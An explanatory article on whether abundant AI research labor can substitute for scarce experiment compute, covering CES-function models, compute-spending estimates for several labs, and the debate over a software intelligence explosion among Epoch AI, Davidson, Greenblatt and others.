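# Can abundant AI research labor replace experiment compute?

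## Research labor, experiment compute and why cheap ideas get tested first

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic improve their models by training larger ones on more chips and by looking for better methods, such as a new architecture or a more efficient training procedure. The search for better methods has two main inputs, cognitive labor and experiment compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking that people or AI systems do for research. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses for research runs that do not themselves produce a released model. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), researchers supply the ideas and code, compute runs the tests, and more of either is of little use without enough of the other.

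AI systems are now making research labor cheap. If a lab gained a million AI researchers but no new chips, the extra labor might make up for the shortage of compute, or it might make the shortage worse. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out the intuition on each side. Researchers with more time can design each experiment more carefully and choose better which ones to run, so labor might replace a good deal of compute. But ideas must eventually be tested, and the decisive tests tend to need a lot of compute.

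AI labs use computing power in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model, experiment compute goes into the research runs around it, and inference compute is used to run a model once it exists. In company accounts, inference mostly means answering customers, but a lab can use the same chips to run AI systems that do research. According to Whitfill and Wu, the number of AI researchers a lab can run equals its inference compute, multiplied by the quality of its algorithms and divided by the compute that one researcher needs. With a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers can therefore leave less compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also treats the three as separate inputs, any of which could run short while the others are plentiful.

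### One idea from proposal to adoption

A researcher at a hypothetical lab suspects that changing the attention layer (the part of a language model that relates each word to the others) would let the model learn the same things with less training. The final training run for the lab's next released model will use $400 million of chip time. The amounts here are invented to show where the money goes.

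The proposal requires almost nothing except thought. The researcher spends a week on reading, algebra and the logs of old runs, and perhaps another week writing the code. Then the lab trains two small models, one with the change and one without, each at a thousandth of the final run's budget. Together they cost $800,000. Comparing them fairly takes considerable labor, since the change may look good only because nobody tuned the ordinary model's settings as carefully.

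If the change helps, the lab repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, for $10 million in all, to see whether the advantage grows or fades as models get bigger. It then spends $100 million, a quarter of the final budget, on a single run. Economists of AI call a run close in size to the largest training runs of its time a near-frontier experiment. To save money, the lab may skip the matching run without the change and compare the result with the trend line from its earlier models.

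The change then goes into the recipe for the released model. The final run counts as training compute, and the lab would have paid for it anyway.

The work in this example shifts from mostly labor in the early steps to mostly compute in the late ones. The last test accounts for about nine-tenths of the spending on experiments, and the researchers mostly wait while it runs. A million extra researchers could quickly produce many more proposals. They could not increase the number of $100 million runs, though they might make some of them unnecessary.

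Real labs work through stages roughly like these. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in *Turning compute into intelligence*, an article in the investor newsletter Air Street Press, described a cost-benefit test for each experiment. Those that pass go to the people who decide on the big training runs, who aim to reduce uncertainty before committing the compute. Some in the industry call the preparatory experiments "derisking runs".

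When a lab adopts a good idea, its algorithmic efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their simplest measure is based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The training compute needed to match its prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Labor and experiment compute together produce gains of this kind.

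### Ranking ideas when compute is short

A lab with more ideas than it can test needs some rule for choosing among them. If researchers' time were the scarce input, the sensible rule would be to prefer the ideas with the most expected gain per hour of work, and a test that used a great deal of compute but only an afternoon of someone's attention would rank high. When compute is scarce, the natural score for an idea is

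expected gain per unit of compute = (chance that it works × gain if it works) ÷ compute needed to test it.

The lab tests ideas from the top of the list down until the budget runs out. When the list has many ideas, the score of the last one tested is roughly the marginal value of compute, meaning the extra research progress that one more unit of experiment compute would bring.

Say a lab has 60 units of compute and three candidates:

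- A new schedule for the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model) costs 1 unit to test. It has a 50% chance of saving 0.4% of training compute, for a score of 0.2.
- A new architecture costs 50 units and has a 20% chance of saving 30%, for a score of 0.12.
- A new data mix costs 60 units and has a 40% chance of saving 6%, for a score of 0.04.

The lab tests the schedule and then the architecture, but not the data mix. The architecture will probably fail and uses most of the compute budget, but it is still worth testing, so the rule doesn't exclude ideas that need a lot of compute or are unlikely to work.

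Cheap ideas still have a large advantage because the costs of testing differ so much. In the attention example, the small pair of runs cost $800,000 and the near-frontier run cost $100 million. To rank equally, an idea that only the near-frontier run can test needs 125 times the expected gain of one that the small pair can settle. Few ideas are that much better than the alternatives, so a lab that follows the rule will reasonably run many small tests and a few large ones.

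Ranking ideas by score goes wrong when errors in the estimates favor tests that need little compute. One cause is that small runs can mislead. A trick may help a small model but not a large one, and some methods may only start to help at sizes that small runs never reach. A lab that takes small results at face value keeps the trick and discards the method, while appearing to use its compute efficiently.

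Bias toward cheap ideas is the tendency to test ideas because they need little compute, and to pass over ideas that need more but may be worth more. The other cause of this bias is that researchers underestimate the value of ideas that need a lot of compute to test. They estimate the odds of success from past experience, and they have little experience with ideas that hardly anyone has tested at full scale. They may also overlook what a success would lead to. An architecture that works can open up a year of further improvements, which a better learning-rate schedule will not.

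Counting small and large experiments cannot show whether a lab has this bias or is spending its money well, since both lead to mostly small tests. Comparing the progress from the last million dollars spent on each kind is more informative. If the million spent on large experiments brought more progress, the lab has been testing too many cheap ideas. This comparison would require records of what each experiment cost and what it eventually contributed.

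### Substitutes, complements and the CES function

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. If labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a lab with σ = 2 uses 2% more labor per unit of compute. A lab with σ = 0.5 uses only 0.5% more, because the extra labor would have too little compute to work with.

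The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one caps output no matter how much of the other is available. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

The usual formula with this property built in is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). With K for experiment compute and L for cognitive labor, effective research effort F is

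F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The exponent ρ (rho) determines σ through σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

Now hold compute at 1, set γ to one half, and let labor grow.

| Labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
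|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With σ = 0.5, a million times the labor doubles research effort, and no amount of additional labor can raise it beyond that. With σ = 2, the same increase in labor raises effort about 250,000-fold. The answer therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly, and published estimates of it disagree.

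A lab with abundant labor still values extra chips, even when labor substitutes well for compute. In this example, the marginal value of compute starts at 0.5 in all three columns. When labor rises to 100, it climbs to 1.96 with σ = 0.5, to 5 with σ = 1 and to 2.75 with σ = 2, so the lab would pay more for an extra chip in every case. In that sense, the shortage gets worse almost regardless of σ, but σ determines whether the lab can keep making progress without the extra chip.

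Verbal descriptions are a poor guide to σ for similar reasons. Tadepalli says that researchers without compute cannot learn what works, which sounds like a case of complements. But Tadepalli represents this with a formula borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that multiplies a power of labor by a power of compute. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which output requires both inputs but more labor still raises it without limit.

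In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on research effort, F, raised to a power of at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate work or get in each other's way. It also depends on how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The model doesn't account for differences in quality among researchers, so a million mediocre AI researchers and a few brilliant ones could have the same value of L, the quantity of labor.

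There is a further choice about what to count as K. The obvious candidate is raw computing power. Whitfill and Wu also try the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford, which they write as

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute).

If a lab's research compute equals the compute of its largest training run, it can run one experiment at full size. The factor x allows for extrapolation. If researchers can reliably predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the lab can run a thousand experiments. By this measure, a lab that buys ten times as many chips is no better off if its largest training run also grows tenfold. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they increase the effective compute for research and training by the same factor. A higher x would help, but Whitfill and Wu mostly treat x as fixed, which amounts to assuming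 that AI researchers extrapolate no better than people do. Anyone who expects abundant research labor to relieve the compute shortage will want to question that assumption first.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Labs seldom publish how they divide their chips. The estimate outsiders cite most often comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the industry, and covers OpenAI in 2024. Press reports based on documents OpenAI had shared with investors put its spending that year at $3 billion on "training" compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI added the two together, for about $5 billion of R&D compute.

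It then estimated the cost of the released models' final runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute.

The 90% figure is an upper bound on the share that went to experiments, because it also covers generating synthetic data (training text that models write), some of which went into the released models. Even so, experiments very probably used several times as much compute as the final runs. Whitfill and Wu, working from the same kind of press report, took OpenAI's research compute to be one third of its training compute. The two figures differ so much because OpenAI's "training" category evidently includes much more than final runs.

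Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual in spending so little of its R&D compute budget on final runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and most of their models were documented well enough for outsiders to estimate the cost of the final runs. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies despite their very different sizes. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over the period, and Z.ai spent $216 million.

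These are shares of spending, and the experiments' share of actual computation is probably smaller. Denain and Wu point out that chips work less efficiently during research than during a final run, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. For a lab short of chips, spending is arguably still the better measure, since a chip sitting idle between two experiments is unavailable for other work.

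Denain and Wu also looked for evidence that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. If so, these companies should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu drew no conclusion because they had data on only three companies and the error bars were wide.

These companies also spend more on compute than on labor. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on all its staff, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on all its staff.

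Spending has grown a great deal since then, but the newer figures do not separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and reported in September that the company has committed to about $50 billion for compute of all kinds in 2026. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, according to press reports. Its IPO filing gives a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. That puts R&D compute at about $4.5 billion or more, so Anthropic seems to have spent more on it in those six months than in all of 2025. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You's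 *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Cunningham and colleagues list the split of R&D spending among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in the field, and ask labs to publish it. Anthropic has made a start with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which proposes regular public reporting of compute allocation. The company estimates that AI-driven research took about 12% of its AI R&D compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

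## The view that abundant labor makes experiments the scarce input

Machine-learning theory seldom predicts which change to a model will help, so researchers usually have to train a model and look at the result. This is why some people expect experiments to become the scarce input. Tom Davidson, who doesn't find the argument convincing, summarizes it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025): "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." Better planning gets more out of each chip, but only up to a point. After that, another million AI systems writing experiment code would be waiting for the same chips.

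Skeptics argue that even a lab with perfectly planned experiments would slow down if its stock of chips stayed the same, though an optimist might expect it to keep moving very fast without speeding up further. The skeptics reason that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more experiments, and a lab whose experiments are already as efficient as they can be needs more chips to run them.

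The argument challenges the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, the better algorithms let a lab run more or smarter AI researchers, and progress accelerates without new hardware.

### Epoch AI's evidence for a compute bottleneck

In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil modeled research with thinking as its only input. They warned that this model would overstate the chance of an explosion if experiments also matter and better software doesn't much reduce the compute experiments need. Hardware and software had historically improved at similar rates. One explanation Besiroglu and Erdil offered is that bigger computers let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient.

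Erdil and Matthew Barnett went further in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They write that an explosion would be about as likely as not if thinking were the only input. They think that assumption is probably wrong, because research also needs data from experiments, and the two inputs are probably complements to some degree. In that case, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Continuing it would then require building and installing more chips, which AI could speed up only if companies used it throughout the chip industry and its suppliers.

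Part of Erdil and Barnett's evidence is that, among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that compute matters, but grant that it can't show how far labor could replace compute. Even the first conclusion is shaky, because labor has grown nearly as fast and could also explain the progress. Staff numbers at frontier labs rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

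Erdil and Barnett also point to earlier automation. Software libraries, and later language models, took over much of the programming in research, and new equipment replaced much of the manual lab work, yet science did not speed up dramatically. Presumably the remaining tasks held it back. They acknowledge that this is evidence about tasks within research, and only indirectly about the tradeoff between labor and experiments. It also predates the coding agents of 2026, so it is weak evidence about what happens when AI systems do most of the thinking.

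They borrow an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labor and capital from US manufacturing. They argue that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient. They call all this evidence low-quality and don't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, but they treat a software explosion as unlikely by default.

Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work fully. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, they dismissed an intelligence explosion but predicted explosive economic growth. These views are compatible because, if AI progress depends on chips and power plants as well as thinking, it speeds up most when AI also helps build the chips and power plants.

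Some people closer to the labs say compute is already scarce. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that AI labs are limited by compute for experiments, not by the number of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who said the program would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute. That works out to roughly 0.7% more speed for each extra 1% of compute. This is one person's offhand guess, and even if extra compute is very valuable today, that doesn't show that labor is a poor replacement for it.

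### Why ideas get harder to find

Economists often describe the growth of a technology with an equation from Charles Jones's work in the 1990s. Here A is algorithmic efficiency and F is research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × F^λ.

The constant θ sets the overall speed. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises, and λ measures how much progress increases when a lab adds effort all at once. If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

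Besiroglu and Erdil focus on the ratio r = λ/β. In a fully automated lab that needs no experiments, more efficient algorithms allow proportionally more AI researchers to run on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much playing strength each update adds. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is below 1, but not clearly so. Their middle estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were all above 1, but each rests on a single data point about progress. An earlier study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole.

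In their Stockfish estimate, Besiroglu and Erdil measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. Their best-measured case therefore shows how progress responded to more experiments, along with whatever thinking went into them. This matters for the skeptics' argument because the estimate can't show what would have happened if the developers had thought harder and run the same number of tests.

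Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed this kind of evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and found suggestive but very uncertain signs that r exceeds 1 for AI software. Counting published papers, a common measure of effort, misses both ideas from other fields and academic work that the labs pick up. Ho and Whitfill recommend targeted experiments because the historical data are too weak to settle the matter.

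Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, looks at the whole feedback loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam says the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, partly because ideas get harder to find and keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that this forecast could also be wrong.

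Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calculation leaves a much smaller gap. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without additional chips or people if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so it would need to less than double to reach that threshold, and they think it has been increasing. Such a wide difference between estimates from the same model suggests that neither deserves much weight.

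The supply of experiments affects how long any acceleration could last. If better models and experiment compute are strong complements, the 9% will shrink as models improve while the stock of chips stays fixed. A loop that passed the 15% mark could then fall back below it. In a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors considered experiments, data, training compute and inference compute as possible bottlenecks. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

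### Waste when many AI researchers work at once

A lab might also gain little from abundant labor because it can't use that much labor well. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the more agents and compute a lab applies to a problem, the more repetition and loss it gets. He expects AI models to become central to their own development while progress looks more linear than exponential.

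The main example is that agents are already useful for lowering a model's prediction error on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. The best researchers are valuable because they make many methods work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things.

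Lambert's friction differs somewhat from Epoch AI's bottleneck because it would exist even with plenty of chips, and better AI researchers might reduce it by learning to judge how methods fit together. It also makes a chip shortage worse. If a thousand agents propose variations on the same idea and the lab can't tell which are redundant, it uses scarce chips to run duplicate experiments.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses a related limit, the amount of labor and compute that a research project can use at once. Teams of AI agents are one way to raise that limit. In the past, methods for coordinating research improved fast enough that a shortage of people or equipment was usually the bigger problem. That could change if automation makes research inputs grow much faster than before.

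### The ceiling on progress when compute is fixed

The CES function turns the skeptics' argument into a number. Set today's labor and compute both to 1, so that today's research effort is also 1. Now keep compute at 1 and let labor grow without limit:

F(1, L) = [γ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. At ρ = −0.4, a million times the labor brings it down to 0.004. The labor term disappears, which leaves

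maximum effort = γ^(1/ρ).

Davidson writes the weight γ as α, sets it to 0.5, and takes the result directly as the maximum pace of progress relative to today's. The table gives that maximum for several values of ρ, along with the maximum for a larger weight on compute.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling if γ = 0.5 | Ceiling if γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 4.2 |
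| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

The manufacturing figure that Erdil and Barnett use corresponds to ρ = −0.4. With equal weights, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make progress only about 6 times as fast as today, or about 32 times as fast if ρ = −0.2. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because labs can redesign experiments in ways that factories can't.

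A high ceiling has little effect until labor is very abundant. At ρ = −0.2, a hundred times the labor gives 6 times the effort, compared with 10 times if there is no ceiling (ρ = 0). A million times the labor gives 24 times the effort, compared with 1,000 times. Skeptics and optimists who disagree only about whether ρ is −0.2 or 0 would therefore expect fairly similar results from the first few million AI researchers, if those researchers increase useful labor a hundredfold.

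The ceiling also helps explain the claim that an explosion would fizzle before a tenfold gain in efficiency. Erdil and Barnett didn't show how they got there, and the Forethought note can only guess. One way to reproduce it is to combine the ceiling with the equation for ideas getting harder to find. A lab with unlimited labor starts at its maximum effort, and its growth rate then falls as A rises. It is back to today's growth rate once A has risen by a factor of

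(maximum effort)^r.

With a ceiling of 5.7 and r = 1, the pace drops back after a 5.7-fold gain. With the Stockfish value of r, 0.83, it drops back after a 4.2-fold gain. Both gains are less than tenfold, as Erdil and Barnett said. At ρ = −0.2, the pace drops back after an 18-fold to 32-fold gain. At the average rate of the 700-fold gain since GPT-2, even a 32-fold gain would take less than four years.

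These ceilings depend on the weight γ about as much as on ρ. Because the formula starts from today's inputs, γ is the percentage by which research effort rises when a lab gets 1% more compute today. Davidson set γ to 0.5 because labs pay researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that both inputs are valuable. But Cunningham and colleagues show that γ equals compute's share of the research budget if a lab spends efficiently. MiniMax's R&D compute cost about three times as much as its staff, which would put γ near 0.75. The Gemini researcher's guess of fivefold progress from tenfold compute suggests a similar value.

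With γ at 0.75, the ceiling falls to about 2 at ρ = −0.4 and about 4 at ρ = −0.2, so skeptics could argue for lower limits than those usually attributed to them. But the spending figures are a rough guide, because staff costs cover everyone the company employs, and R&D compute includes final training runs and some inference compute for AI systems that already do research. Counting that inference compute as labor, for example, would bring γ back toward one half.

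### How much dearer experiments become

A ceiling exists only if σ is below 1, but compute gets more valuable relative to labor at any finite σ. For the CES function, the marginal values of the two inputs are

compute: γ × K^(ρ−1) × F^(1−ρ)
labor: (1 − γ) × L^(ρ−1) × F^(1−ρ).

Dividing the first by the second removes F. Since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ,

value of compute relative to labor = [γ/(1 − γ)] × (L/K)^(1/σ).

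When γ is one half, this equals (L/K)^(1/σ). Suppose a lab goes from equal amounts of labor and compute to a hundred times as much labor as compute.

| | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the value of a unit of compute relative to a unit of labor | about 250 times | 100 times | about 6 times |
| Compute's share of total marginal value, starting from 50% | 72% | 50% | 6% |

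Even at σ = 2.58, where labor replaces compute fairly easily, a unit of compute becomes six times as valuable relative to a unit of labor. This ratio would stay the same only if the two were perfect substitutes, with an infinite σ. The skeptics therefore don't need a low σ to argue that abundant labor makes experiments relatively more valuable.

The second row shows what does depend on σ. Multiply the quantity of each input by its marginal value, add the two, and compute's share of the total is

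γK^ρ ÷ [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ].

This share is also the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more compute. At σ = 0.83 it rises from one half to about 72%, so the lab's progress depends more and more on getting chips. At σ = 2.58 it falls to about 6%. Each unit of compute is then worth six times as much as a unit of labor, but the lab has a hundred times as many units of labor, so labor contributes far more in total.

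Epoch AI and Davidson use the CES function to study the overall pace of research. Applying it to the choice between ideas is an inference from their formula, not a claim they make. The inference assumes that a lab weighs the compute and labor each test uses by their marginal values.

Suppose two ideas promise the same gain. Testing one takes 10 units of compute and 1 unit of labor, and testing the other takes 1 unit of compute and 10 units of labor. If a unit of labor is worth as much as a unit of compute, the two tests use inputs of equal total value. After the hundredfold rise in labor per unit of compute, the first test's inputs are worth nearly ten times as much as the second's at σ = 0.83 and about four times as much at σ = 2.58. As the relative value of labor falls further, it becomes negligible, and the lab ends up ranking ideas by expected gain per unit of compute.

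The calculation assumes that each test needs a fixed amount of compute, so it leaves out the possibility that abundant labor could find a way to test the same idea with less.

### Greenblatt's objection

In an online discussion, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Davidson that the ceiling calculation depends on the unstated assumption that labor and compute are balanced today, so that the bottleneck begins just as labor starts to grow. Greenblatt thinks such a balance would be an astonishing coincidence, since compute has grown much faster than labor.

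To show the problem, Greenblatt imagines a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is about as good as a typical lab employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Real labs, with ordinary human staff, are already much faster than that. The formula is symmetric in labor and compute, so someone in a world with today's researchers but only an abacus could likewise conclude that modern chips would make research only a few times faster.

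Greenblatt also appeals to history, saying that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, while labor at the frontier has grown by three or four. Compute per researcher has therefore risen at least 10,000-fold. At ρ = −0.4, if compute accounted for half of total marginal value in 2012, it would account for only about 2.5% now, and labs should be spending almost everything on people, but they spend more on compute. If the inputs are instead balanced today, extra researchers would have been nearly useless in 2012, which Greenblatt also doubts.

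Davidson accepted much of this. The historical argument counts against a simple CES function with raw compute as an input, and Davidson said anyone who uses such a function should set ρ above −0.2. With equal weights, that puts the ceiling above 32.

Davidson disagreed about the starting point. Labs compete for top researchers, and those researchers want more compute, which is direct evidence that neither input is a hard bottleneck at present. In Bob's world, a lab would pay almost nothing for extra chips, because Bob couldn't use the ones already there. In the abacus world, an extra researcher would be worth almost nothing. The ceiling argument assumes that the inputs are in balance, so nobody in either world could make it.

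Davidson also thought the skeptics could avoid the historical objection by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, as Whitfill and Wu do. Davidson guessed that the number of such experiments had shrunk slightly over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than labs' compute, while labor had grown about tenfold after allowing for duplication and declining quality. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in labor per experiment raises compute's share of marginal value from 50% to about 72%. Labor would still be useful, and labs would have to keep buying chips just to run the same number of large experiments, which fits their actual spending.

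Greenblatt's other thought experiment is harder to answer in this way. In it, a company has OpenAI's resources, but its employees think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guesses that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a company whose employees were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as OpenAI's best, should progress perhaps ten times faster, since it would be surprising if the benefit of better researchers stopped at exactly OpenAI's current level.

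A skeptic can reply that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, whereas real researchers complain of having too little. Davidson raised that reply but didn't find it very plausible. The slow company could still use extra chips to search automatically through many architectures or to run every experiment at full size. Davidson noted that evolution produced intelligence by trying things on an enormous scale with hardly any thought. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version of the ceiling, but not a fatal one, because a skeptic could still insist that more compute would be useless to the slow company.

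## The view that more thinking reduces the need for experiments

Davidson accepts that research needs experiments but thinks a lab with abundant labor could learn far more from each chip than labs do today. In the Forethought note, Davidson suggests it would come up with better ideas, design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop them early and optimize all the software involved. Davidson concludes there is a good chance that compute would slow a software intelligence explosion only in its late stages.

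In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate a 30% to 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware once AI systems could do all AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that experiment compute is a plausible bottleneck, but he doubts it would slow progress decisively.

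Two sources give more detail on how labor might save compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the size of each saving in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

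### Ways to get more from each chip

Better ideas save compute because fewer experiments fail. Suppose a lab tests each idea in a $100 million run and adopts one in five, so that each adopted idea costs $500 million in large runs. If better judgment raises the success rate to two in five, the cost falls to $250 million. One interviewee thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that AI researchers might pick more of those. Another said that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get at it.

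Better experiment design gets more information from each run. A single experiment can test several changes at once, or rule out other explanations for a result so that nobody has to repeat the experiment. Extra labor can also catch mistakes before a run starts. One researcher who was interviewed counted it as a bug when someone runs an experiment and only then realizes that the question was misguided, and thought that avoiding all such bugs would bring a significant gain. Ordinary coding errors probably waste less compute, because labs tend to find them in small runs before starting large ones.

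Smaller runs could save the most compute, if their results carry over to large models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI was predicting how well a known method would perform, which is easier than predicting whether a new method will work at scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models might have dropped it.

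Early stopping requires someone to watch each run, and labs don't have enough people for that. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. AI systems could follow every run and end it once the answer was clear. A lab that stopped a $100 million run a quarter of the way through would save $75 million. The risk is that the lab would reject a method that starts slowly but would have overtaken the alternative later.

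Optimizing the software stack, meaning all the code between a researcher's idea and the chips, lets the same chips do more work. The chips' maximum speed limits these gains, so a lab that reaches 40% of it, for example, could get at most 2.5 times as much work from the same chips. One interviewee thought labs already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments.

Faster coding would also let a lab shift chips between teams more freely. In an example from Kokotajlo and Lifland, a team with 20% of a company's compute is given all of it. Today the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If AI systems wrote the code almost instantly, the team might go five times as fast.

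Some research needs hardly any compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention machine-learning theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Labs could also analyze their past runs more closely. Eth and Davidson suggest comparing each new result with all the earlier ones. An interviewee pointed out that AI systems could read the entire research literature, which no person can. Another interviewee, however, thought past experiments offer limited guidance about what to try next.

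### How much these savings might add up to

Kokotajlo and Lifland made separate guesses for two kinds of AI system. The first, a superhuman coder, writes research code 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, has the same advantages in all research work, including choosing experiments.

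| Source of speed-up | Superhuman coder | Further gain from superhuman researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most valuable project | 1.5–3 | 1.5–3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 |
| Fewer bugs, less waste, early stopping | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Better judgment from more thinking | – | 2–8 |
| Better judgment from smarter researchers | – | 1.5–5 |
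| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8–1 | 0.3–1 |
| Total speed-up over today | 5.8 | 417 |
| Figure they adopted | 5 | 25 |

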